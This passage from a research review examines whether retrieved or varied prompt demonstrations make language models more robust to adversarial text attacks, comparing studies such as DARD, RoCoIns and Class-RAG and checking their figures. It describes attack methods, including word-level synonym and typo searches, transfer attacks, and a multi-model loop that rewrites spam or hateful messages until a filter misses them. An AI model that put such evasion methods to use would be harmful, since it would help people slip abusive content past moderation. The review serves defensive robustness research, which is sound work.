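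Finally, the paper's description of the pool can't be right for RTE. It lists 872 test inputs, but the paper's table of datasets lists 277 for RTE, and 872 is the size of SST-2's test set. It also reports that retrieval produced 7,293 distinct training examples, nearly three times as many as RTE has. Even with 872 inputs, one retriever choosing eight examples for each could produce at most 6,976. Three retrievers choosing from SST-2's pool could produce 7,293, so the team may have described the wrong dataset. The results clearly belong to RTE, since the undefended figures match those in the main experiment.

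SBERT's clean accuracy with DARD is 72.16% in one table and 74.16% in another. The second figure is probably the intended one, because the published success rates for TextFooler and BERT-Attack follow from it. Neither figure is a possible score on 277 questions. DARD would have raised SBERT's clean accuracy by 2 points if 74.16% is right, and left it unchanged if 72.16% is right.

### Altered examples in fixed prompts

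DARD changes the pool of examples and lets the retriever choose from it. In *On Robustness of Prompt-based Semantic Parsing with Large Pre-trained Language Model*, Zhuo, Li and colleagues (2023) instead put altered examples straight into the prompt. They tested how well Codex, an OpenAI code-writing model that newer models have long since overtaken, translated English questions into database queries. The questions came from two datasets, GeoQuery (geography) and Scholar (academic papers). Every question in a given test got the same demonstrations, so the experiments did not directly test retrieval.

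The team altered the test questions in seven ways. Five changed individual words, for example by adding typos or inserting extra words. Another paraphrased the whole question, and the last added a meaningless string such as "who is who; what is what" to the end. For each question and type of change, the team generated 20 versions and kept the ten closest in meaning, and a person then chose the best one. This is a milder test than TextFooler because the team did not search for the most damaging version. With no demonstrations, Codex's accuracy on GeoQuery fell by 3 points with typos and 25 with paraphrasing.

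The main measure in the study is robust accuracy, the share of previously correct answers that survive the change:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{\text{questions answered correctly before and after the change}}{\text{questions answered correctly before the change}}$$

If Codex answers 80 of 100 original questions correctly and still gets 60 of those 80 right after their wording is altered, its robust accuracy is 75%. Questions it got wrong at first don't count, even if it answers the altered versions correctly.

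To test altered demonstrations, Zhuo and colleagues started with ten ordinary demonstrations for GeoQuery and five for Scholar. They then doubled each set, either by adding an altered copy of each demonstration or by adding more ordinary ones. The row for altered copies averages the results for the seven kinds of change.

| Demonstrations | GeoQuery, robust | GeoQuery, clean | Scholar, robust | Scholar, clean |
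|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary set | 77.3 | 74.4 | 53.1 | 23.1 |
| With altered copies | 78.0 | 74.6 | 54.3 | 34.6 |
| With as many extra ordinary examples | 78.7 | 79.7 | 56.0 | 40.3 |

Altered copies raised robust accuracy by about a point on each dataset, while additional ordinary examples raised it by 1.5 and 2.9 points. The one exception was paraphrased copies on Scholar, which reached a robust accuracy of 56.6%, compared with 56.0% for additional ordinary examples. The ordinary examples also improved clean accuracy far more.

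Paraphrases also did best among the altered copies on GeoQuery, and typos did worst on both datasets. Zhuo and colleagues suggest that examples help more when their language is more varied. A typo adds almost nothing new, while a new question adds new wording and a new database query.

This raises a doubt about DARD, because Yu and colleagues had no similar control, such as adding the same number of new, unaltered examples to RTE's pool. If that had raised robustness by as much, the benefit would have come from the larger pool and not from the alterations.

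### Mixing clean and altered examples

A larger prompt can help simply because it contains more demonstrations, so *RoCoIns* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) kept their number constant. In a prompt with six demonstrations, for example, three would be ordinary and three would be altered versions of the same texts. The team chose the demonstrations at random and tested two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and GPT-3.5-turbo. The test sets were altered versions of five standard language tasks, from the AdvGLUE collection, and three sets of restaurant reviews.

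They also rewrote the instructions as computer code, with the task defined as a Python class. The abstract credits the full method with lowering GPT-3.5-turbo's average ASR by 5.66 points, but most of that came from the code:

| Prompt | text-davinci-003, ASR | GPT-3.5-turbo, ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions, clean examples | 20.02 | 20.93 |
| Code instructions, clean examples | 17.58 | 17.29 |
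| Code instructions, clean and altered examples | 16.47 | 15.27 |

Replacing half of the examples with altered ones lowered the ASR by 1.1 points for text-davinci-003 and 2.0 for GPT-3.5-turbo. More than half of the GPT-3.5-turbo reduction came from one test set, QQP, in which models judge whether two questions mean the same thing. Its ASR there halved from 18.5% to 9.2%. On RTE, where DARD did so well, altered examples left text-davinci-003's ASR unchanged and raised GPT-3.5-turbo's by 1.4 points.

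Zhang and colleagues report clean accuracy for the first two kinds of prompt but not for the third, so the effect of the altered examples on clean accuracy is unknown. Each altered example takes the place of a new one, and new examples helped more in the Codex study.

Neither study selected altered examples by their similarity to the input. DARD did, and its gain with SBERT was more than ten times as large. Retrieval may be what makes altered examples useful. The jailbreak examples also worked best when they matched the attack. But the studies also differ in model, task and type of attack, and nobody has compared retrieved and random altered examples in the same experiment.

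### More examples and more varied ones

Zhuo and colleagues increased the number of ordinary demonstrations from 5 to 50 on GeoQuery and reported that robust accuracy rose steadily. The last row of this table is calculated from their accuracies.

| Demonstrations | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on original questions | 66.5 | 74.4 | 79.7 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 84.6 |
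| Accuracy on altered questions | 53.4 | 56.8 | 60.4 | 62.6 | 64.4 | 66.6 |
| Robust accuracy, as published | 75.67 | 77.28 | 78.74 | 80.44 | 82.07 | 83.22 |
| Highest robust accuracy possible | 80.3 | 76.4 | 75.9 | 76.5 | 77.1 | 78.7 |

With ten or more demonstrations, the published robust accuracies are too high to be consistent with the other figures. With 50 demonstrations, Codex answered 84.6% of the original questions correctly. If 83.22% of those answers had stayed correct when the questions were altered, Codex would have answered at least 70.4% of the altered questions correctly, but the table gives 66.6%.

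The last row is accuracy on altered questions divided by accuracy on original ones, so one minus that ratio is the ASR under Yu and colleagues' definition. That ASR is 20% with 5 demonstrations, 24% with 20 and 21% with 50. More demonstrations clearly made Codex more accurate on both kinds of question, but the share of its accuracy lost to the alterations hardly changed.

Choosing more varied demonstrations had a larger effect. The most successful method used TF-IDF to represent each training question as a list of word counts, with more weight on rare words, much as BM25 does. It then used k-means clustering to sort the questions into as many groups as there were places in the prompt, 50 for GeoQuery and 10 for Scholar. The prompt included the question closest to the centre of each group, so the demonstrations had very different wordings.

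| How the fixed set was chosen | GeoQuery, altered questions | GeoQuery, robust | Scholar, altered questions | Scholar, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters by TF-IDF | 77.7 | 85.10 | 31.4 | 62.6 |
| Clusters by spelling (edit distance) | 74.4 | 82.40 | 30.3 | 60.7 |
| Clusters by sentence embedding | 68.9 | 78.02 | 29.8 | 60.2 |
| At random | 66.6 | 73.22 | 25.4 | 56.0 |
| The most predictable questions | 45.7 | 50.82 | 7.5 | 47.2 |

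The random set's robust accuracy on GeoQuery is 73.22% here but 83.22% in the earlier test with 50 random demonstrations. Zhuo and colleagues attribute the difference to a separate run, but accuracy on the altered questions is 66.58% in both places, and two random draws are unlikely to agree to the second decimal. If 83.22% is correct, TF-IDF clustering's lead in robust accuracy shrinks from 12 points to 2. Its lead in accuracy on the altered questions is 11 points either way, which makes it safer evidence that variety helped.

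On GeoQuery, the methods rank in the same order by robust accuracy as by variety of vocabulary, measured as the number of different words divided by the total number. That ratio was 10.3% for the TF-IDF set, 6.4% for the random set and 3.2% for the most predictable questions. The ranking on Scholar is almost the same. Varied vocabulary may not be the cause of the higher robust accuracy, because a set with more varied questions probably also shows the model more kinds of database query.

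### Similarity and variety combined

Because its prompts were fixed, the Codex study can't tell us whether varied examples beat similar ones. Xiao, Zhao and Huang (2025), in *The Role of Diversity in In-Context Learning for Large Language Models*, made that comparison on newer models, though only with unaltered inputs. Their combined method, TopK-Div, chooses demonstrations one at a time. It starts with the example most similar to the input, then repeatedly adds the one with the highest value of

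$$\alpha \cdot \text{similarity to the input} + (1-\alpha)\,(1 - \text{average similarity to those already chosen})$$

The similarities are cosines between SBERT embeddings, and $\alpha$ was 0.5 in the main tests. A candidate with a cosine of 0.9 with the input and 0.95 with the example already chosen scores 0.45 + 0.025 = 0.475. A candidate with cosines of 0.7 and 0.4 scores 0.35 + 0.30 = 0.65 and is chosen first, since the near-duplicate would add little. DARD avoids near-duplicates more crudely, by allowing only one version per family.

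Xiao and colleagues also tested a method that builds a varied subset of 100 examples and then picks the most similar ones from it. These are the accuracies on GeoQuery with eight demonstrations:

| Selection | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 23.1 | 24.4 | 22.2 |
| Similar examples from a varied subset | 38.6 | 42.1 | 39.1 |
| Most similar | 72.0 | 71.0 | 70.5 |
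| Similarity and variety combined | 78.7 | 76.3 | 77.9 |

On this task, similarity matters far more than variety, but adding some variety to similar examples brings another 5 to 7 points. Codex may have managed with a fixed set because its prompts also described the database's tables and contained up to 50 examples.

On SST-2, by contrast, the most similar examples gave the highest accuracy with all three models, at both four and eight demonstrations, and beat the combined method by 0.1 to 1.4 points. On reading comprehension, even random examples usually beat the most similar ones. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the models can already do that task, so the examples mostly teach them the format of the answers.

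Variety also helped when the pool didn't match the inputs. The combined method overtook pure similarity when classifying SST-2 reviews with examples from a pool of Amazon product reviews. An attack also makes inputs less like the pool, so some variety might help against attacks too. It could also hurt, because similar examples seem to protect the model only when enough of them have the input's correct label. SET-BSR, which selects for coverage as well as similarity, gave mixed results on test sets written to mislead models, so existing evidence doesn't settle whether variety helps against attacks. Running TextFooler against a model that uses the combined method would test this with little extra effort.

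### Retrieval in later defences

Content moderation systems have since used retrieval in a similar way. *Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a system at Meta that decides whether a request to an AI system is safe. The system retrieves the two most similar safe examples and the two most similar unsafe ones, so the labels are always balanced, and passes them to a version of Llama 3 8B trained to use them. Its library contains ordinary requests, not altered ones.

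The team compared the retrieval model with the same model trained without retrieval, on requests disguised in eight ways, such as typos, look-alike characters and split words. The maximum score, 1, means the system ranks every unsafe request above every safe one. Retrieval raised the average from 0.908 to 0.938 on requests like those in training. The largest gain was on look-alike characters, from 0.697 to 0.805. On a second test set, the average rose only from 0.915 to 0.920, and with a different embedding model it fell to 0.901. The retrieval model also learned from written explanations during training, so retrieval may not account for all of the improvement. None of the disguises involved searching for a weakness.

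Adding relevant examples to the library made a much larger difference. On requests from an unfamiliar source, the score rose from 0.229 to 0.791 when the team added examples from that source. On disguised requests, it rose from 0.235 to 0.677, though none of the new examples was disguised. New ordinary examples were also very valuable in the Codex study. *CARO* (2026) found that Class-RAG still did poorly on difficult moderation cases, and suggested that a fixed library often lacks a close enough example.

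Retrieval can also help produce the altered examples. Duan, Zhou and Li (2026), in *Fight Poison with Poison*, trained a detector of machine-written text. For each attack, their system retrieves the most human-looking and the most machine-looking text from a pool, and a language model uses the pair to guide its rewrite of a passage to escape detection. The detector then trains on the rewritten passage. This lowered the average ASR under four attacks to 10%, 3.7 points below the best earlier detector. Unlike DARD, the method changes the detector's weights. Duan and colleagues warn that simply adding adversarial examples can make training unstable and lower clean accuracy when there is little data, so they added a second training objective to stabilise training.

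### What each method costs

Yu and colleagues present DARD as a less compute-intensive alternative to adversarial training because it needs no fine-tuning. But both methods require attacking thousands of examples first, which can take longer than the training. Most attacks in the study took 1 to 2.5 hours on one or two A100 processors, for test sets averaging about 680 inputs. At that rate, three attacks on 7,293 examples would take roughly 30 to 80 hours, though DARD's shorter prompts would reduce this. By comparison, Meta's team fine-tuned Llama 3 8B for Class-RAG in less than 3.5 GPU hours, without any attacks.

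| Method | Work in advance | Work for each input | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar examples | Index the pool | Search, then process a new prompt | Text only |
| Fixed varied set | Cluster the pool | None beyond the usual | Text only |
| DARD | Attack the examples, index the larger pool | Search, then process a new prompt | Label probabilities |
| Adversarial training | Attack the examples, fine-tune | None beyond the usual | Weights |

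DARD has a larger advantage over full adversarial training, which attacks the model again as its weights change. DARD is also easier to update, because a developer can add examples of a new attack to the pool without retraining. Chen, Shen and colleagues estimate that updating a library takes minutes to hours, while retraining a moderation model takes days to weeks. Since the training run was short, most of the retraining time must go into collecting, labelling and testing.

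Fine-tuning has also become less demanding. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) describes a method for classifiers built from language models that trains small adjustments to the model's internal representations. It generates the attacks on a smaller copy of the model that keeps only the most important neurons. This weakens the case for DARD when developers have access to the model's weights, but not when the model is available only through an online service.

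DARD and the mixed prompts in *RoCoIns* keep the number of demonstrations the same, so they add little to the length of each prompt. Methods that add attack examples to an existing prompt make it longer. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) tested such examples against malicious instructions hidden in emails, and reports that they add about 100 tokens plus 200 for each example, or 1,700 tokens for eight. In one of its comparisons, the average score was almost the same with the examples (0.283) as without them (0.287).

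Some of these drawbacks may be avoidable for typos. *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2026) lists spellchecking among existing defences. A spellchecker could turn "dlul" back into "dull" before either the retriever or the model sees it, without needing any attacked examples. A fair test of DARD against TextBugger should therefore include a spellchecker as a baseline. Spellchecking would not help with synonyms, so tests against TextFooler and BERT-Attack would show what the altered examples add.

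## Do the findings hold for larger and newer models?

Yu and colleagues successfully attacked four other models, and found that prompts altered to fool a small model fooled larger ones less often. They did not say whether retrieval kept its advantage over random selection on any of these models, and no later study appears to have checked. Newer models seem to resist synonym swaps much better than LLaMA-2-7B did, which would leave retrieval fewer errors to prevent, although typos still lower their accuracy.

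### Direct attacks on four other models

Yu and colleagues repeated their attacks on LLaMA-2-13B, Vicuna-7B (LLaMA-2-7B further trained to follow instructions), Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. They used only the RTE dataset, with eight retrieved demonstrations, and averaged the results over the three retrievers.

Most of the attacks worked on every model. Vicuna was more vulnerable to TextBugger's typos and to AdvICL, which edits the text of the demonstrations. Gemma, the newest of the four, was more sensitive than the others to changes in the demonstrations' text or labels. Irrelevant demonstrations harmed the newer models less and Vicuna hardly at all.

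LLaMA-2-7B was therefore not unusually easy to fool. But these tests provide little evidence about retrieval. The paper has separate charts for random selection, and its discussion does not compare random selection with retrieval on the new models.

RTE is also a poor dataset for that comparison because retrieval's effect there depended heavily on the retriever. With LLaMA-2-7B, BM25 lowered the attack success rate (ASR), but SBERT raised it slightly. Averaging over the retrievers hides such differences. Yu and colleagues did not test other models on sentiment or question types, where retrieval had helped more reliably.

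### Attacks transferred to larger models

Attacking LLaMA-2-70B and Mixtral-8x7B directly would have been too slow and expensive, so the team attacked smaller models and gave the altered prompts to the larger ones. This is called a transfer attack. Mixtral is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each piece of text to only a few of several sub-networks.

Most attacks transferred between models of similar size, with an attack success rate of 15% to 40%. At those rates, a model that answered 75% of the original questions correctly would answer between 45% and 64% of the altered ones correctly, and guessing would score about 50%. AdvICL did not transfer. Swapping labels was less effective against models trained to follow instructions.

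The average ASR was 6 points lower on LLaMA-2-70B than on LLaMA-2-13B, and Yu and colleagues concluded that larger models tend to be more robust. Another explanation is that the attack chose its changes to fool LLaMA-2-7B, which may be less similar to the 70B model than to the 13B one. A direct attack on the 70B model might find other words that work. The difference is also small, at about 12 answers if a model gets about 200 of RTE's 277 questions right.

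Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model, was no more robust than Mistral-7B-Instruct, with an attack success rate that was similar or higher. Earlier work on image models had found mixtures of experts more robust. Yu and colleagues suggest that altered words may cause the router to choose less suitable experts, but they did not examine the routing.

### Synonym swaps on newer models

Four studies help show how much the threat has changed. Wang and Lin's TextFooler attacks on BERT and similar classifiers provide a baseline for older models.

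In *JevAdvBench*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attacked Jev, a commercial model that returns a decision, such as a probability or one of several options, instead of text. Their 862 questions cover tasks such as customer support and content moderation. For the synonym attack, a language model proposed replacements for the most important words, and the search chose among them using Jev's probabilities.

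Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, tested GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B on spam, hate speech, toxic comments and false political claims, with no demonstrations in the prompt. They compared their attacks with PromptAttack, an earlier method by other researchers. PromptAttack prompts a language model to add typos, substitute synonyms or paraphrase, without working out which changes would do the most damage.

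In *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026) ran TextFooler and three similar attacks on a small classifier, then tested the altered claims on fact-checking systems, three of which use recent language models with web search.

| Target | Attack | Model used to choose the changes | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
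| BERT, on SST-2 | TextFooler | The target | 92.8 |
| LLaMA-2-7B with random demonstrations, on SST-2 | TextFooler | The target | 43.7 |
| Jev | Synonym swaps | The target | 9.1 |
| Three recent fact-checking systems | TextFooler | A small classifier | 1.2 to 3.1 |
| GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B | PromptAttack | None | 0 to 1.2 |

The Jev result is the closest to the main test, because the attack could search against the model itself. The search was extensive: successful attacks took a median of 109 queries on single words and 578 on single characters. But the questions were different, and language models reviewed the synonym-altered texts and removed 31% of them, mostly because the correct answer might have changed. Yu and colleagues had no such filter, so their rates may include more invalid attacks. This alone is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 30 points.

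The lowest rates in the table may make models look more robust than they are. When Hu and colleagues tried only the first altered text that their system proposed, changes to characters, words or sentences succeeded 0.8% of the time. With the full search, the three kinds of change together succeeded 13.4% of the time. PromptAttack's failure therefore shows that GPT-4o copes with undirected changes, as even BERT partly could, but not how it would cope with a search.

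Transferred attacks can also improve. *SEP-Attack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) attacks several models together, changes more words than it needs to, and then restores the words that contributed least. It reports much higher success rates than earlier transfer methods.

Very high confidence can also make a model look more robust than it is. Wang and Lin describe earlier research on this "illusion of robustness". If a model is almost certain of every answer, changing one word barely affects its probabilities, and the attacker can't tell which words matter. An attack that doesn't rely on those probabilities might still work. Newer models could look more robust for this reason, and so could models that use retrieval, if similar demonstrations make them more confident.

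Bethany and colleagues' results also suggest that BM25, which retrieves by matching words, may be vulnerable to rewording. TextFooler succeeded 23.9% of the time against ClaimBuster, an older fact-checker that also finds evidence by matching words. ClaimBuster often found too little information about a reworded claim, which the study counted as an error. The system is older in other ways too, but one would expect this weakness when an attacker can change the words used for retrieval.

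### Typos still reduce accuracy

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, put random typos in 10% of the words in each prompt. They either replaced one letter with its neighbour on the keyboard or swapped two adjacent letters. These are the average accuracies, in percent, over four tests of reading, common sense and maths:

| Model | Original text | Neighbouring key | Swapped letters |
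|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 90.8 | 81.5 | 85.8 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning on | 90.5 | 75.8 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 79.8 | 81.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9 | 73.2 | 70.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6 | 55.0 | 53.9 |

GPT-5.4 has successors, but it is far more capable than LLaMA-2-7B and still lost 5 to 9 points, even though nobody had searched for damaging typos. Reasoning increased the loss to 9 to 15 points. Hu and colleagues compared a small decision model with a version trained to reason, and found that attacks using typos, synonyms and paraphrases succeeded about equally often against both (6.2% and 6.1%). Neither result suggests that reasoning protects a model against this kind of change.

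Larger models do better in some tests but are still vulnerable. When letters were swapped in maths problems, Llama 3.1 8B lost 28 points and a 70-billion-parameter model lost 13. *LANTERN* (2026) found that, among small open models, larger ones were not reliably more robust to typos.

The effect of typos also depends on the task. On BoolQ, where the model reads a passage and answers a yes-or-no question, much as in RTE, Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy fell from 87.8% to about 81% with either kind of typo. On maths problems, swapped letters lowered it from 84.5% to 56.9%. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) reports a similar contrast. With typos in 10% of the words, Qwen models' accuracy hardly changed on XNLI, a multilingual version of the MNLI task.

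Zhu and colleagues attribute the losses to typos that break familiar words into odd fragments, which draw the model's attention away from useful evidence. The damage is worst when the garbled word carries information that appears nowhere else in the prompt, such as a number in a maths problem. If this is right, retrieved demonstrations might help a model recognise the subject or tone of a garbled review but couldn't restore a missing fact, although nobody has tested this.

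Spellchecking did not consistently restore accuracy in the same study, so it may be a weaker defence against TextBugger than it first appears.

Typos do more damage when an attacker searches for the most harmful ones. Hu and colleagues' character attack changed 24.1% of Jev's correct decisions, even though it could not alter digits. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) reports that typos lowered Gemini-3.1 Pro's success rate on one olympiad maths problem from 60% to 30%, and Qwen3.5's on another by the same amount. These are selected examples, so they don't indicate how often typos have such a large effect.

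### Rewriting the whole message

Attackers no longer have to change one word at a time. Sultana and colleagues used language models to rewrite a whole message in a loop:

1. One model explains why the target gave the message its label.
2. Another turns the explanation into instructions for changing the message.
3. A third rewrites the message.
4. A fourth checks that the meaning is still close to the original.
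5. If the target still gives the right label, or the meaning has changed too much, the loop starts again, up to eight times.

The attack succeeded against GPT-4o on 47% to 52% of spam messages, 75% of toxic comments and 97% of hateful or offensive ones, at about seven cents per message. Some of these successes may be invalid, because rewriting a hateful message may have made it milder. A language model also checked whether each rewrite was similar to the original. When Llama-3-70B did this check in a simpler version of the attack, it accepted many rewrites that kept only fragments of the original.

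Resistance to TextFooler doesn't make a model safe from someone who wants to evade a filter. Yu and colleagues did not test retrieval against whole-message rewriting. Rewriting could remove most of the words that BM25 relies on, but an embedding retriever might still find messages with a similar meaning.

### How much could retrieval still add?

Retrieval can improve robustness only by saving answers that the attack would otherwise destroy. For every 100 inputs, the number saved is

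$$\text{clean accuracy} \times \text{ASR with random selection} \times \text{share of losses prevented}$$

with clean accuracy in percent and the other two terms as fractions. In the main test, Instructor prevented 8.3% of the losses. The last column below shows what the same share would be worth for newer models. None of the newer models had demonstrations in this comparison, so their ASR is only a stand-in for the rate with random selection.

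| Model and attack | Clean accuracy | ASR | Answers lost per 100 inputs | Answers saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B, average of three attacks | 79.9 | 59.0 | 47.1 | 3.9 |
| Jev, searched typos | 92.9 | 24.1 | 22.4 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning, random typos | 90.5 | 16.2 | 14.7 | 1.2 |
| Jev, searched synonyms | 92.9 | 9.1 | 8.5 | 0.7 |

(Jev's clean accuracy is probably a little too high. About two thirds of the reference answers were Jev's own consistent answers, although other language models agreed with nearly all of them.)

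Retrieval might prevent a larger or smaller share of the losses on a newer model, but even a perfect defence against synonym swaps could save Jev only 8.5 answers per 100. A developer choosing between random and retrieved demonstrations for such a model would have more reason to compare accuracy on unaltered text, where a difference of one or two points would outweigh the last row of the table. The developer would also have to weigh this smaller benefit against the risk from planted or edited demonstrations, and nobody has measured whether that risk has shrunk too.

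### Where small models still use retrieved examples

The argument for retrieval is stronger where developers use small models. The clearest documented case is content moderation, as in Meta's Class-RAG and the study of defamatory German tweets. In the tweet study, however, retrieval barely beat random selection.

Small decision models have other uses in filtering. According to Hu and colleagues, an open-source gateway called Agentgateway can use Jev to block harmful requests before they reach a chatbot. Sultana and colleagues tested spam detection with Llama-3-70B, which they chose partly because the older Llama-2-13B was not consistently accurate without examples. Spam filtering is a plausible use for retrieved demonstrations, but neither study describes a filter that uses them.

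Developers still use small classifiers related to BERT. These don't take prompts, so retrieving demonstrations can't protect them. Without a defence, the three that Wang and Lin tested on SST-2 fell to between 7% and 9% accuracy under TextFooler.

### Has anyone repeated the comparison?

No published study appears to compare random and retrieved demonstrations under word-level attack on any model released since early 2024, including reasoning models. The closest studies used fixed test sets written to mislead models, rather than attacks aimed at the model being tested. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* defends a model by changing only its examples, but those examples are rows of data instead of text.

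Prompts with hundreds of demonstrations are also untested. Yu and colleagues used at most 16, and the study of Codex used up to 50 but did not compare retrieval. The difference between retrieval and random selection should shrink when a prompt holds a large part of the pool. A random draw of 500 examples from RTE's pool of 2,489 has an 83% chance of including at least one of the eight that a retriever would rank highest. With SST-2's pool of 67,348, the chance is only 6%, so retrieval could still make a difference there.

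A replication on a robust model would need a much larger test. If researchers tested each method on separate inputs, they would need about 1,600 correctly answered inputs per method to have an 80% chance of detecting the original drop in ASR, from 59.0% to 54.1%, at the 5% significance level. If the starting rate were 9.1% and retrieval cut it by the same proportion, they would need about 22,000 per method. Testing both methods on the same inputs should reduce these numbers, but RTE's 277 questions would still be far too few.
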